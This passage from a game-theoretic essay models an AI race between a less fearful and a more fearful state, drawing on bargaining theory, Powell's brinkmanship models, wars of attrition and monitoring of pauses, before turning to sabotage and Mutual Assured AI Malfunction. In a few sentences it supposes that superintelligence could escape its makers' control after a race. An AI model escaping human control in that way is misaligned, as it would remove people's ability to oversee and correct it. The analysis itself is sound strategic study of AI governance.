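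Bargaining can also turn a lower fear of catastrophe from a handicap into an advantage. In the extension of RAND's game, both states raced, which gave State L 5 and State H 1, when mutual restraint would have given them 6 each. If they could make a binding agreement to divide the total of 12, Nash's rule would give State L 8 and State H 4. State L would get more than the 6 it gets from ordinary mutual restraint, and State H would still get more than the 1 it gets from racing.

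Because a settlement avoids the race, State L keeps its 70% even if it has badly underestimated the danger of catastrophe, whereas the gain it expects from racing depends on its estimate of that danger being right.

### What a breakdown would mean

Neither Zeuthen nor Nash explained why a rational state would follow these rules in a real negotiation. Under Zeuthen's rule, the side with the lower critical risk should concede, but nothing forces it to. In 1986 the economists Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky supplied a reason. In one of their models, two bargainers take turns making offers, and after every rejection the talks may break down for good. Each side offers just enough to make the other prefer accepting now to risking a breakdown.

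Suppose that each rejection has a 10% chance of ending the talks, and that a breakdown starts the race with a 5% risk of catastrophe. State L gets about 72% if it makes the first offer and 68% if State H does. As the chance of breakdown per rejection shrinks, both figures approach the 70% given by Nash's rule. The outcome depends heavily on what follows a breakdown and very little on how likely each rejection is to cause one.

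If the states keep racing while they talk, the race might end in a victory or a catastrophe before they agree. The formula still applies as long as each state is equally likely to win, with *q* as the proportion of such endings that are catastrophes. In a pure contest of risk-taking, only a catastrophe can interrupt the talks. The breakdown payoffs are then −2 and −10, and State L gets virtually everything, even if each round of talks adds only a tiny risk. State L would still get virtually everything if the two payoffs differed by only 1.

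State L does much worse if the race can begin only by choice. Suppose that both sides are equally impatient and either may walk out and start a race. At a 5% risk, a mutual race is worth 0.375 to State L, less than the 0.5 it would get from an even split. State H can therefore ignore State L's threat to race, and the two sides divide the prize evenly. State L's lower fear helps it only if its best alternative is worth more than half the prize. With a solo risk of 10%, for example, racing alone is worth 0.7 to State L, so if State H would stay out, State L could insist on 70%.

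A less fearful state gains more in negotiations when the talks could collapse by accident than when someone would have to end them deliberately. This gives State L, the less fearful state, a reason to keep the situation a little unstable during negotiations, as Schelling's theory would predict. It also gives State H a reason to ask for a pause before the talks start, since a pause that holds while they negotiate removes the risk of an accidental collapse.

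### Would State L keep its promise?

Both states must also keep to a settlement after signing it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that two rational, well-informed states face a trust dilemma over superintelligence, in which mutual restraint is preferable and achievable. But if the states fear catastrophe unequally, State L may prefer to cheat.

A state that secretly broke the pause would be racing alone, so the earlier limits apply. State L would keep to an even split only if the solo risk were above 16.7%. At a solo risk of 10%, State L would cheat and State H wouldn't.

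*The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it. If so, the solo risk is highest when cheating looks most rewarding, which is somewhat reassuring. But State L responds to its own estimate of the risk, which may be low because it doesn't accept this argument.

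A larger share could keep State L from cheating. State L has no reason to cheat if its share is at least 1 − 3 × solo risk, and State H has none if its share is at least 1 − 11 × solo risk. A division can satisfy both conditions if the solo risk is above about 7.1%, so between 7.1% and 16.7% an unequal agreement can hold where an equal one would fail. If a second racer adds no danger, Nash's division satisfies both conditions across that range.

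When the risk is below 7.1%, no division works without some way of catching cheats. At a 5% risk, for example, secretly racing alone is worth 0.85 to State L and 0.45 to State H, while the 70–30 settlement gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Even State H, despite its fear of catastrophe, therefore can't be relied on to keep its promise.

Each state might also cheat out of fear that the other will. Schelling studied this mutual suspicion in a model of surprise attack. In his example, two players both want peace most, but each has a known probability of attacking irrationally. At 20% each, both still choose peace, and their worries about each other's worries don't lead to war. At 80% each, both attack. If only one is at 80%, the other attacks in self-defence. Likewise, an AI pause would fail if State H distrusted State L enough and thought joining a race was safer than being left behind.

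Monitoring helps only if getting caught leads to something State L wants to avoid. Suppose State H would respond to cheating by racing too, which would raise the risk from 10% to 14%. A mutual race is then worth 0.15 to State L, so State L would keep to an even split if State H is at least 36% likely to catch the cheating in time.

But if a second racer would raise the risk from 10% to 15%, State H wouldn't carry out the threat, because its expected loss would rise by 0.5, more than the 0.425 it could hope to win. State L could cheat openly and still expect State H to stay out. To deter cheating, State H would need a punishment that doesn't add to the danger from AI, such as trade sanctions, and that reduces State L's payoff by more than the 0.2 it gains by cheating.

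## Powell's brinkmanship when fear is hidden

If both governments know which of them fears catastrophe less, State H gives way before a standoff begins. But neither government can observe how much the other fears catastrophe, and each has a reason to seem bolder than it is. Between 1987 and 1990, the political scientist Robert Powell published a series of models in which each side knows only its own resolve. In these models, the less fearful state can lose, and how much it wins depends heavily on what its rival believes. Powell was writing about nuclear powers, so the calculations for State L and State H are again extensions.

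### Moves and beliefs

In Powell's model, a crisis begins when a challenger disputes the status quo. The defender can then quit, attack or escalate. Quitting gives up whatever is in dispute. Attacking means launching an all-out nuclear strike, which is worse than quitting because the other side would retaliate. Escalating means taking a step that might set off a disaster nobody ordered. In *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, a chapter of his 1990 book, Powell distinguishes the possible steps by this "autonomous risk". If no disaster follows, the challenger faces the same choice, and the two sides keep taking turns. *We haven’t got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) uses a similar two-sided model to study the Cuban missile crisis.

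In the shortest version, each side can take at most two steps after the challenge, and then the defender has to submit. If each of the four steps carried a 5% risk, the total risk would be nearly 19%.

Each state knows its own resolve but has to guess its rival's. Each time a rival could quit and doesn't, the other state has more reason to think it is resolute. Suppose State H initially sees a 10% chance that its rival is State L, which never quits, and a 90% chance that it is a bluffer, which stays in half the time at each step. State H's estimate that it faces State L rises to 18% after the rival stays in once, 31% after the second time, and 47% after the third.

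If the rival is a bluffer, State H has become more mistaken with each step. In *Stability and longer brinkmanship crises*, the next chapter of the book, Powell removes the limit on the number of steps and finds that states generally become less likely to escalate as a crisis goes on, and that each becomes surer the other is resolute. So when two irresolute states face each other, their misperceptions grow. Two governments that both feared AI could make the same mistake, each taking the other's continued racing as a sign of confidence.

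### Testing a rival's nerve

State H can take a step itself and see how its rival reacts, rather than wait for evidence. Suppose the rival demands that State H drop out of the race. As before, winning is worth 1, conceding is safe and worth 0, and State H's perceived cost is 10. State H can concede at once or take a step that adds a 5% risk, perhaps by cancelling some safety tests. Assume for now that a bluffer quits if State H takes the step, while State L stays in and State H then concedes.

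If *b* is the probability that the rival is really State L, the test is worth

0.95 × (1 − *b*) − 0.05 × 10

to State H. This is more than 0 only if *b* is below about 47%. State H therefore gives in to a rival it considers slightly more likely than not to be bluffing. If State L received the same demand, it would test its rival unless it was at least 89% sure that the rival would stay in, because the 5% risk costs it only 0.1. Lower fear makes a state much harder to bluff.

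In this example, however, a bluffer that knew State H would go no further would have no reason to quit. Suppose instead that the rival can stay in only by taking a step of its own, which adds a 10% risk, and that State H then concedes. The bluffer is slightly more afraid than State H, with a perceived cost of 12. Answering the test would be worth 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 to the bluffer, which therefore quits, and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 to State L, which answers.

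State H now faces a second danger if it tests the wrong rival, and it will run the test only if its belief *b* is below 24%. If *b* is above 24%, State H concedes immediately and State L gets 1. If *b* is below 24%, State L has to go through with the contest. It still wins if there is no disaster, but the total risk of disaster is 14.5% and its expected payoff is 0.57, barely more than the 0.5 from a mutual pause.

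Nearly all of State L's gain comes from being believed. A bluffer that State H believes also gets a payoff of 1, much more than State L gets when State H doubts it. In the moratorium game, State L could gain by hiding how little it feared catastrophe, but here it needs to reveal this.

### When the less resolute state wins

A bluffer can't make this demand every time, or State H would start testing it. The equilibrium depends on State H's belief about its rival before any demand is made. If State H puts the chance that its rival is State L at 10%, State L always makes the demand and the bluffer makes it 36% of the time. Any given demand then has a 24% chance of coming from State L, which leaves State H indifferent between testing and conceding. State H concedes to 69% of demands, which makes bluffing and accepting a mutual pause equally good for the bluffer.

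A bluffer that makes the demand therefore wins 69% of the time, even though it is more afraid than State H. The state with the weakest resolve also sometimes wins in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, which presents Powell's first model in the series.

Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, reports that a state with greater resolve can be less likely to prevail and can have a lower expected payoff. Powell also reports that raising a challenger's stake in the status quo may not make a challenge less likely, that reducing misperception can make a crisis more dangerous, and that severe conflicts of interest are less likely than milder ones to lead to a crisis.

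The small example reproduces several of these effects. If both sides knew that the bluffer's perceived cost was 20 instead of 12, State H would have to concede 75% of the time, up from 69%, to make bluffing worthwhile. So the 12-cost bluffer is more resolute but wins less often, because State H tests it more often. This matches Powell's 1987 finding that some states are more likely to escalate against a more resolute rival. If a mutual pause were worth 0.6 to the bluffer instead of 0.5, State H would concede more often, but the bluffer would still make the demand 36% of the time, because that figure depends only on State H's payoffs. On this logic, a more generous offer to a rival might not stop it from challenging.

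Better information can be dangerous for a similar reason. If State H initially put the chance of facing State L at 30%, it would concede to every demand, and the chance of catastrophe would be zero. If its spies' reports lowered that estimate to 20%, it would test some demands, and the overall chance of catastrophe would rise to about 2%.

These odds come from a mixed equilibrium and are as suspect as the ones in chicken. It seems much safer to conclude that demands may come from bluffers and that a state may give in to a bluffer.

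A later result appears to contradict Powell's. Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, study a broad class of "contests of nerves" without fixing who moves when. They find that a more resolute state always takes greater risks and expects a better outcome, and they say that this also holds in every model with probabilistic escalation in Powell's 1990 book. But they treat resolve as private, comparing two possible versions of a state that the rival can't tell apart. The bolder version can always copy the more fearful one, and it suffers less if disaster strikes, so it can't do worse. In the example, State L expects 0.86 and the bluffer 0.5. A change in resolve that the rival knows about is different, because the rival then changes its behavior.

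Lower fear is therefore an advantage for State L if nothing else changes, but its rival may behave differently after revising its beliefs.

### How much risk each state will accept

Powell also worked out a simpler model, in which the risk rises steadily and each state decides in advance how high to let it go. He compares this to an auction in which the bids are levels of risk. The higher bidder wins, but both states face the risk that has been reached when the lower bidder quits.

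Each state has a reputation for toughness, τ, which summarises what its rival believes about its resolve. In terms of perceived cost, the rival thinks that the probability of the state's cost being C or more is

1 − exp[−1/(τ√C)].

A higher τ makes a high cost seem less likely. In equilibrium, a state with perceived cost C lets the risk rise to

1 − exp[−τ(own) / (3 × τ(rival)² × C^1.5)].

A state holds out longer if it is less afraid, if its rival thinks it is tough, or if it thinks its rival isn't tough. In Powell's central case, each state thinks there is a 50% chance that the other's resolve, or critical risk, is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%, because it is far from certain to win by going further.

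The table applies the formula to the running example. State L's belief about State H stays at the central case, while State H's belief about State L varies.

| State H's belief about its rival | State L quits at a risk of | State H quits at a risk of | Winner if there is no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure its resolve is 10% or less | 7.1% | 21.5% | State H |
| 50% sure | 21.7% | 2.2% | State L |
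| 10% sure | 80% | 0.05% | State L |

In the first row, State L's actual resolve is 33% and State H's is 9%, yet State H wins. State H keeps going because it expects State L to quit at any moment, and State L knows this and quits first. State H would even go past the 9% risk it would have accepted at the outset, because the danger it has already survived no longer counts. State L loses if State H is more than about 79% sure that State L's resolve is 10% or less.

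In the last row, State L wins with almost no danger. The two states run the highest risk, about 10%, near the 79% mark, where State L's real boldness and its timid reputation cancel out. Powell's own calculations also show that crises are most dangerous when it is unclear which state is more resolute, and become safer as either one becomes clearly more resolute.

Powell used the model to study missile defence, which reduces the harm a state expects from a nuclear attack without stopping the other side from launching one. A defence that works 80% of the time would cut that expected harm from 10 units to 2. By his calculations, a defence would raise the United States' expected payoff in a confrontation with a small nuclear state, because the United States would press harder and its adversary would yield more often. Unless the defence was extremely good, it would also raise the probability of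 a nuclear weapon striking the United States. The probability would rise because the United States would knowingly accept more risk to get its way, not because it was overconfident in the defence.

An AI equivalent might be a government that has hardened its power grid and hospitals against a rogue AI. If State H did this, it would become more like State L, and the two might then seriously contest a crisis in which State H would previously have backed down. State H would be right to feel safer, but its added safety could make the crisis more dangerous.

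### The neutrality of escalation

Barry Nalebuff's *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (1986) contains a result known as the neutrality of escalation. Powell explains that the risk states run in equilibrium doesn't depend on how quickly the danger builds up. If a crisis becomes dangerous faster, states quit sooner, because they care about risk and not about time. Reducing the risk in each week of a standoff therefore may not make the standoff less dangerous.

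In the second row of the table, State H quits when the total risk reaches 2.2%. That would take a little over two weeks if the standoff added 1% a week, and about 22 weeks if it added 0.1% a week. Under these assumptions, safety measures that cut the weekly risk of an AI standoff to a tenth would make it last ten times as long, without changing the winner, the total risk or either state's expected payoff.

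The result requires the states to be able to quit at any level of risk, so it fails if the danger rises in large steps. In the simple test above, where a bluffer quits at once, State H was willing to take a 5% step if it thought its rival was less than 47% likely to be State L. That limit would be 90% with a 1% step and 1% with a 9% step. Small steps let State H call a bluff at little risk, so a bluffing rival would prefer large ones. The release of a powerful new AI model may be a large step, since a government can't release part of it first to see what happens.

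The argument also requires that time itself not matter, which is hard to believe of an AI race. Somebody may finish the AI before the risk reaches the level at which State H would quit, and then a lower weekly risk would reduce the total risk. The race also costs money while it lasts, and a frightened state might be more or less able or willing to spend it than its rival.

### When racing adds capability as well as danger

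In Powell's early models, an escalatory step only adds risk, but military force can also win the disputed territory, and faster AI development can win the race. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of conventional force in nuclear crises, describes the resulting "power-risk tradeoff", in which the actions that put pressure on an adversary also make it more likely to escalate. A state can try to manage this by limiting where it fights, what it attacks, how many forces it uses and for how long, but the article concludes that it should rarely be able to do so and still use enough force to win. In an AI race, a government might push ahead with military and commercial systems but keep AI agents from doing AI research unsupervised, though it could lose the lead as a result.

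Powell built the trade-off into a later model, *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015). The challenger chooses how much force to use, and more force makes greater nuclear risks possible. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. Powell finds that when extra force raises the nuclear risk more steeply, intense fighting becomes rarer and low-level fighting becomes more common. If the same held for AI, evidence that all-out racing was very dangerous might make it rarer but lead to more small attempts to get ahead.

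Lower fear can help State L here even if State H doesn't believe that State L is less afraid. Suppose both states are developing AI slowly, with an even chance of winning and a 2% risk of catastrophe. A state that speeds up alone raises its chance of winning to 65% and the risk to 6%. Speeding up alone raises State L's expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.49. If State H sped up alone, its own payoff would fall from 0.29 to 0.01. If State L sped up and State H matched it, the chances of winning would be even again and the risk would be 10%. State H would then get −0.55, compared with −0.27 for staying slow, so it stays slow.

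State L gets a 65% chance of winning without having to persuade anyone. State H only has to see what State L does, and State L is not bluffing because its extra speed is real. State L gains an advantage over its rival, but its payoff of 0.49 is still just under the 0.5 it would get from a mutual pause.

A bluffer benefits from the extra capability too. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005), mobilising an army is costly but also improves a state's chances in a war. Bluffing is possible in equilibrium in this model, unlike in models where a signal has only one of these effects. Data centres are also costly and add capability, and a government that builds them partly to look determined still has them if its rival isn't impressed. State H therefore can't infer much about State L's fear from State L's spending on AI.

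Kenkel and Schram show that their rule about resolve can fail when the direct costs of risky actions differ between more and less resolute states. In their first example, a defender can take a mild action with a 5% risk of war or a strong one with a 20% risk. When neither action has a direct cost, the more resolute defender picks the strong one and the less resolute defender picks the mild one. In their second example, the strong action has an extra direct cost of 0.3 for the more resolute defender but only 0.05 for the less resolute one, and the less resolute defender now takes the 20% risk. In an AI race, State H might likewise move faster than State L if State H could get chips and electricity much more cheaply.

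### More force, less time

In Powell's 2015 model, adding force always adds danger. Schram (2025) argues in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* that more force can increase or reduce the danger, depending on whether it makes the two sides more equal. Evenly matched armies fight for longer, which gives accidents more time to happen, whereas overwhelming force can end a war quickly.

In Schram's model, a defender chooses how much to arm, which sets its probability *p* of winning if there is no nuclear exchange. A challenger then decides whether to fight for the prize, and the defender decides whether to fight back. During the war, nuclear accidents occur at a rate *n*, and the conventional fighting ends at a rate of α/[*p*(1 − *p*)]. The probability of a nuclear exchange is

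*np*(1 − *p*) / [*np*(1 − *p*) + α].

If *n* and α are equal, this is 20% when the sides are evenly matched and about 8% when one has a 90% chance of winning.

If we ignore the direct costs of fighting in the running example, a state with perceived cost C prefers fighting to conceding only if its chance of winning is above 1 − α/(*n*C). When *n* and α are equal, this threshold is 50% for State L and 90% for State H. State L can therefore hold its ground without any lead, while State H would need a large one. If State H's chance of winning is between 50% and 90%, neither state is willing to fight, and whichever claims the prize first keeps it.

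If the accident rate doubles, the limits rise to 75% and 95%. An evenly matched State L that would have fought before now gives way if State H moves first. It needs a large lead to make its threat credible again. Schram finds that nuclear danger can likewise force a defender to arm more to remain willing to fight. When both sides value the prize highly, the danger can instead deter the challenger and reduce the arms the defender needs.

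The model seems to imply that a quick, decisive win in AI is better than a long, close race. That conclusion depends on the danger coming mainly from the length of the contest, but in an AI race much of the danger may come from speed itself. If a sprint halves the length of the race but triples the weekly risk, the total risk rises by about half. Schram leaves to future research the possibility that rapid decisions or a larger first strike could raise the risk of escalation, and for AI that case seems at least as plausible as the one in the model. The finished AI could also escape control after the race, whereas the nuclear danger in Schram's model ends with the war.

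### Nuclear assumptions in an AI race

Powell gives two conditions for using brinkmanship models outside the Cold War. Some outcome must be worse for both sides than giving in, and the steps they take must raise the chance of that outcome. An AI race could meet both conditions, provided a second racer adds danger. If it doesn't, State H can't make itself safer by quitting, however convincing State L is.

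The importance of belief probably carries over best to AI rivalry, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to nuclear weapons. If State H doubts that State L is fearless, it has a reason to test State L, and State L can't remove that doubt by talking, since a bluffer would say the same things. The danger that arises when each government thinks it is the bolder one should carry over too.

Other results hold only if both sides see each step and agree on how dangerous it is. Powell's nuclear rivals face a common risk and differ over how much they would lose or gain. If State L is less afraid because it thinks catastrophe is less likely, the two governments disagree about the risk itself. For example, State H might put the risk of a step at 5% and State L at 1%. State L's willingness to take that step is then a poor guide to how it would behave if it accepted State H's estimate, and new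 evidence about AI safety could suddenly change its resolve.

Survival wouldn't resolve that disagreement quickly. If State H initially considered the two estimates equally likely to be right, surviving ten such steps would raise its confidence in State L's estimate only to about 60%. By State H's original estimate, those ten steps would have carried a 40% chance of catastrophe.

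## Racing until one side pauses

In Powell's auction of risk, neither state knows how much the other fears catastrophe. The war of attrition, a closely related model, can also be solved when both states know this. Two rivals suffer losses for as long as both hold out, and the first to quit leaves the prize to the other. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the game in 1974, and economists have since used it to study strikes, lobbying and firms that refuse to leave a declining industry. In the running example, lower fear at first appears to be a disadvantage, but a slight doubt about whether each state would ever pause reverses that result.

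Suppose both states are racing, with a 5% chance of catastrophe each year until one pauses. The first state to pause gets 0, the other gets a prize worth 1, and the danger ends. Each state sees immediately when the other pauses, and a pause is final. The expected harm from a year of racing is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 for State L and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for State H.

### The equilibrium in which State L usually pauses first

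As in one-shot chicken, each state in the mixed equilibrium must keep its rival indifferent, here between pausing now and racing a little longer. State H loses 0.5 a year by racing on but gains 1 if State L pauses first, so it is indifferent when State L pauses at a rate of 0.5 a year, or about a 1% chance each week. State L loses only 0.1 a year by racing on, so State H keeps it indifferent by pausing at a rate of only 0.1 a year.

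The race ends when either state pauses or a catastrophe occurs, and the rates of these three events add up to 0.65 a year. State L pauses first with probability 0.5/0.65, or 77%. The probability is 15% that State H pauses first and 8% that catastrophe comes first. The race lasts about a year and a half on average. Both states expect a payoff of 0, because each would do just as well by pausing at the start. State L would much prefer a mutual pause, which is worth 0.5.

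The state that fears catastrophe less is again at a disadvantage. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls this kind of equilibrium "quirky" because the stronger player quits faster.

This equilibrium is also only one of many. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, list the conditions that every equilibrium of a war of attrition must meet. At most one side may quit with positive probability at the very start. If the game continues, both sides quit at constant rates that keep each other indifferent between quitting and continuing, for as long as the game lasts. Either state could therefore be the one that may quit at the start, with any probability from 0 to 1. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, show that equilibria without mixing always exist, while mixed ones exist only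 under certain conditions.

Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, find that only equilibria without mixing survive if payoffs fluctuate randomly and the two sides would get different amounts by quitting, even if the fluctuations and the difference are both tiny. This result is a good reason to discard the 77%, but it doesn't settle which state gives way.

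### A 1% chance of never pausing

Doubt about whether a rival will ever quit can determine which side concedes first. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1986), in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, gave each player a small chance of following a fixed, irrational strategy. For some choices of that strategy, only one equilibrium survives, and in it the weaker player concedes immediately. Abreu and Gul developed the idea for bargaining, with stubborn types that make a demand and never accept less. Waiting hurts the bargainers in their model because they are impatient. A model in which waiting risks catastrophe instead is an adaptation of theirs.

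Suppose each state thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is stubborn, meaning it will never pause. A stubborn state's leaders might not fear AI at all, or they might have lost the power to stop their own laboratories. Myatt models the second possibility as "exit failure", in which a player tries to quit and can't.

A stubborn state never pauses, so the probability that State L ever pauses can't exceed 99%. At a rate of 0.5 a year, the probability that State L has paused reaches 99% when e^(−0.5*T*) = 0.01, which gives *T* = 4.6/0.5, or 9.2 years. If State L is still racing after that, it must be stubborn. At a rate of 0.1 a year, State H would need 4.6/0.1 = 46 years to prove that it is stubborn.

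In equilibrium these two dates must be the same. If State H learned after 9.2 years that State L was stubborn, it would pause immediately. But a State L that wasn't stubborn would foresee this and refuse to pause just before then, so it couldn't have been pausing at a steady rate until that date. State L must therefore also become certain after 9.2 years that State H is stubborn. Because State H pauses at a slow rate, this can happen only if most of its chance of pausing comes at the very start.

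Let *c* be the probability that State H is still racing after that first moment. It then pauses at 0.1 a year until only the 1% chance of stubbornness remains:

*c* × e^(−0.1 × 9.2) = 0.01.

This gives *c* = 0.01 × 2.51, or about 2.5%. State H gives way at once with probability 97.5%.

State L's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.975, and State H's stays at 0. The chance of catastrophe falls from 8% to about 0.2% because the race usually ends before it becomes dangerous. State H's slow rate of pausing made it the likely winner before, but now puts it at a disadvantage because it needs five times as long to prove that it is stubborn.

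In the rare case that State H doesn't give way at the start, State L raises its estimate of the probability that State H is stubborn from 1% to 40%. From then on, State L is again more likely to pause first. Myatt describes a similar effect, in which the weaker player might exit at the start, so staying in enhances its reputation for "craziness".

If each state sees the same chance *z* that the other is stubborn, State H gives way at once with probability

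1 − *z*^(1 − State L's C / State H's C).

The yearly danger doesn't appear in the formula. As in Nalebuff's neutrality result, a lower danger makes the contest longer without changing who wins.

State L's advantage grows much more gradually with the gap in fear than in some of the earlier models. If the chance of stubbornness, *z*, is 1% and State H's perceived cost is 10, State H gives way at once 90% of the time when State L's cost is 5, 60% when it is 8, and only 4.5% when it is 9.9. Under risk dominance and brinkmanship with known resolve, State L won outright even with a gap as small as the last one. In this model, with that gap, *z* would have to fall to about one in 10³⁰ before State H gave way at once even half the time.

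### What would cancel State L's advantage

State H could do better if State L initially thought it more likely to be stubborn. To match State L's 9.2 years, State H would need that probability to be 0.01^(2/10), or about 40%, compared with 1% for State L. The table keeps State L's probability at 1% and varies State H's.

| Chance that State H is stubborn | Who may give way at once | Probability | State L's payoff | State H's payoff |
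|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | State H | 97.5% | 0.975 | 0 |
| 10% | State H | 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 20% | State H | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 39.8% | Neither | – | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | State L | 68% | 0 | 0.68 |

These payoffs are for states that aren't actually stubborn. State L does as well as it would from a mutual pause only if State H gives way at once at least half the time. State H no longer does so once its figure reaches about 20%, so State L has a reason to prefer a mutual pause long before its advantage disappears. State H gains nothing from its growing reputation until the figure passes 40%, but after that its prospects improve very quickly.

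A reputation of 40% against 1% seems hard for State H to acquire. If anything, State L would more naturally be seen as stubborn, because State H already knows that State L worries less. State H might still acquire the reputation if a law or a powerful faction made a pause politically impossible, but State L would have to believe that only State H faced this constraint.

In Abreu and Gul's model, a bargainer also becomes stronger by demanding less, but this would barely help State H. If State H demanded only half the prize while State L demanded all of it, State H would still give way at once with probability 96.8%, because State L's expected loss from continuing to race would still be much smaller than State H's.

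People seem to understand the value of looking stubborn. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory and found that subjects imitated the stubborn types the experimenters had introduced.

### When each state only guesses at the other's fear

So far, each state has known the other's perceived costs and has been unsure only whether the other could pause at all. If each must also guess the other's costs, the problem of multiple equilibria returns. *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) shows that there is generally a continuum of equilibria under private information.

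Myatt removes the surplus equilibria in three ways. Players may be unable to quit, they may face a deadline, or the winner may bear part of the loss it would have suffered by holding out as long as it had planned. All three changes have much the same effect. As the change shrinks toward zero, the player that seems weaker quits almost at once, even if it values the prize more. In the AI race, strength corresponds to how long a state can race before its expected harm equals the value of the prize, which is ten years for State L and two for State H. If State L were wrongly thought timid, it could therefore lose to State H without a contest, as in Powell's model.

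In Myatt's results, a player's average strength matters less than the chance that it is extremely strong. With normally distributed beliefs, the player whose strength is less certain is the stronger one, even if its average is lower. In a later paper, *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, Myatt (2025) again finds that greater uncertainty about a player tends to strengthen it. A secretive State H might thus beat a State L known to be mildly worried, because State L couldn't rule out that State H had no fear.

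But "instant exit" is an extreme case. In one of Myatt's examples, the weaker player values the prize two-thirds as much as the stronger one on average, and the deadline is ten times as long as the longest fight the stronger player's average value would justify. A weaker player with a typical value still wins 15% of the time, although it has a 37% chance of valuing the prize more than its opponent.

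There is also some disagreement about when small doubts are enough to select a single equilibrium. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) finds that adding stubborn types does so only if there is an upper limit to how strong a player could be. Myatt derives a single equilibrium even for some distributions without a limit, which is difficult to reconcile with that result. An AI race would have no such limit if a government's perceived cost could be arbitrarily close to zero. The 97.5% figure doesn't depend on this dispute, because it assumes that both states know each other's costs.

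Real wars of attrition often last, although under these theories nearly all would end at once. Myatt suggests that the side that looks weaker may hold on in the hope that new information will change how the two compare. Ramos-Mercado, in *Reasons for Peace*, builds this into a model of war with unequal costs. The weaker side either concedes at the outset or fights until rare news arrives from the battlefield, after which one side may concede immediately. In an AI race, State H might keep racing in the hope that a serious accident would frighten State L. If the accident raised State L's perceived cost from 2 to 10, State H would no longer be at a disadvantage.

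### If the danger changes or the race finishes

If the danger rises predictably from 5% a year, both states' rates of pausing rise in proportion, and State H still gives way at once with probability 97.5%. A prize that shrinks equally for both states has the same effect. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, by contrast studies a contest whose costs vary unpredictably in public view. This contest has a single equilibrium even without stubborn types. Each side surrenders when conditions turn sufficiently against it, and both fight on while conditions are in between, so the contest can last some time.

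A more important omission is that one state may finish the AI while both are still racing. Suppose this happens at a rate of 0.2 a year, an average wait of five years, and each state is equally likely to win. Racing on then brings State L an expected gain of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 a year, which offsets its expected harm. If the average wait is any shorter, State L prefers to race even against a rival that will never pause. State H would prefer this only if the average wait were less than about a year. So when the average wait is between one and five years, State H gives way even if there is no doubt about how stubborn either state is.

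The winner's AI may also be dangerous, and as in Schelling's contest, this helps State H if it distrusts State L's engineers. Suppose State H again puts the risk at 10% for its own AI and 40% for State L's, while State L puts both at 10%. State L then needs to pause at a rate of only 0.077 a year to keep State H undecided, which is lower than State H's own rate of 0.1. If each side has a 1% chance of being stubborn, State L is the one that may give way at once, and it does so with probability 65%.

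### Hidden, faked and reversed pauses

A state gains nothing from being the first to pause if its rival doesn't notice and keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can each stop permanently. The danger lasts as long as either is still developing its technology, and beyond a certain point each would like to stop if the other did too. When they can see each other stop, they don't go past that point. If each learns late that the other has stopped, each wants to stop second, and the race turns into a war of attrition. With a long enough delay, both may race until disaster. In one example, the average delay would have to be more than 15 times the expected time to disaster for this to happen, so even poor monitoring is enough to prevent it if both firms are sure the other is rational.

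A modest improvement in monitoring could make an AI race worse when each firm strongly doubts that the other would stop. Suppose each sees only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. When news of a stop travels slowly, the firms can still agree on a date and stop together. If the average delay falls below about 2.3 times the expected time to disaster, each firm is tempted to keep going until it can confirm that its rival has stopped, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay is below about 0.56 times the expected time to disaster, because a firm that stops first can then count on a quick response.

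State L gains less from winning if State H might fake a pause and keep racing in secret. Suppose this risk lowers the value of an apparent victory for State L to 0.5, while State H fully trusts State L's pauses. State H then has to pause at a rate of 0.2 a year instead of 0.1 to keep State L indifferent between racing and pausing, which somewhat strengthens State H's position. State H still gives way at once with probability 94%, but State L expects only about 0.47, less than it would get from a mutual pause. If State L valued an apparent victory at 0.2, its advantage would disappear.

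Openly resuming after a pause is riskier for the state that tries it. By pausing, State H shows that it isn't stubborn. If it later resumes, it faces a rival that might still be stubborn, and in Abreu and Gul's model a bargainer known not to be stubborn gives in to such a rival immediately. The same logic applies to State L, so a short pause meant as goodwill could make it lose the contest.

If both states pause together, neither gives the other this advantage, and being able to resume can help deter both from racing. In the later model by Fudenberg and Koh, the threat of a renewed race can give each firm a reason to hold back. But the danger in that model lasts until safety research catches up with the leading system. If the system is ahead by a year's full-speed progress and safety research advances at half that speed, both firms must wait two years.

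## When the more fearful state can sabotage its rival

So far, State H could respond to a racing rival only by racing too or by staying out and living with the danger. A third option is to sabotage the rival's project. Sabotage could give State H the punishment it lacked for enforcing a pause, without adding to the danger from AI. It also makes State H's greater fear of a race useful, because that fear gives it more reason to stop one. But sabotage can start a war, and the state that is less afraid of an AI catastrophe may not be less afraid of war.

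### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the best-known version of this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that great powers will disable a rival's project rather than let it build AI far beyond human ability. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

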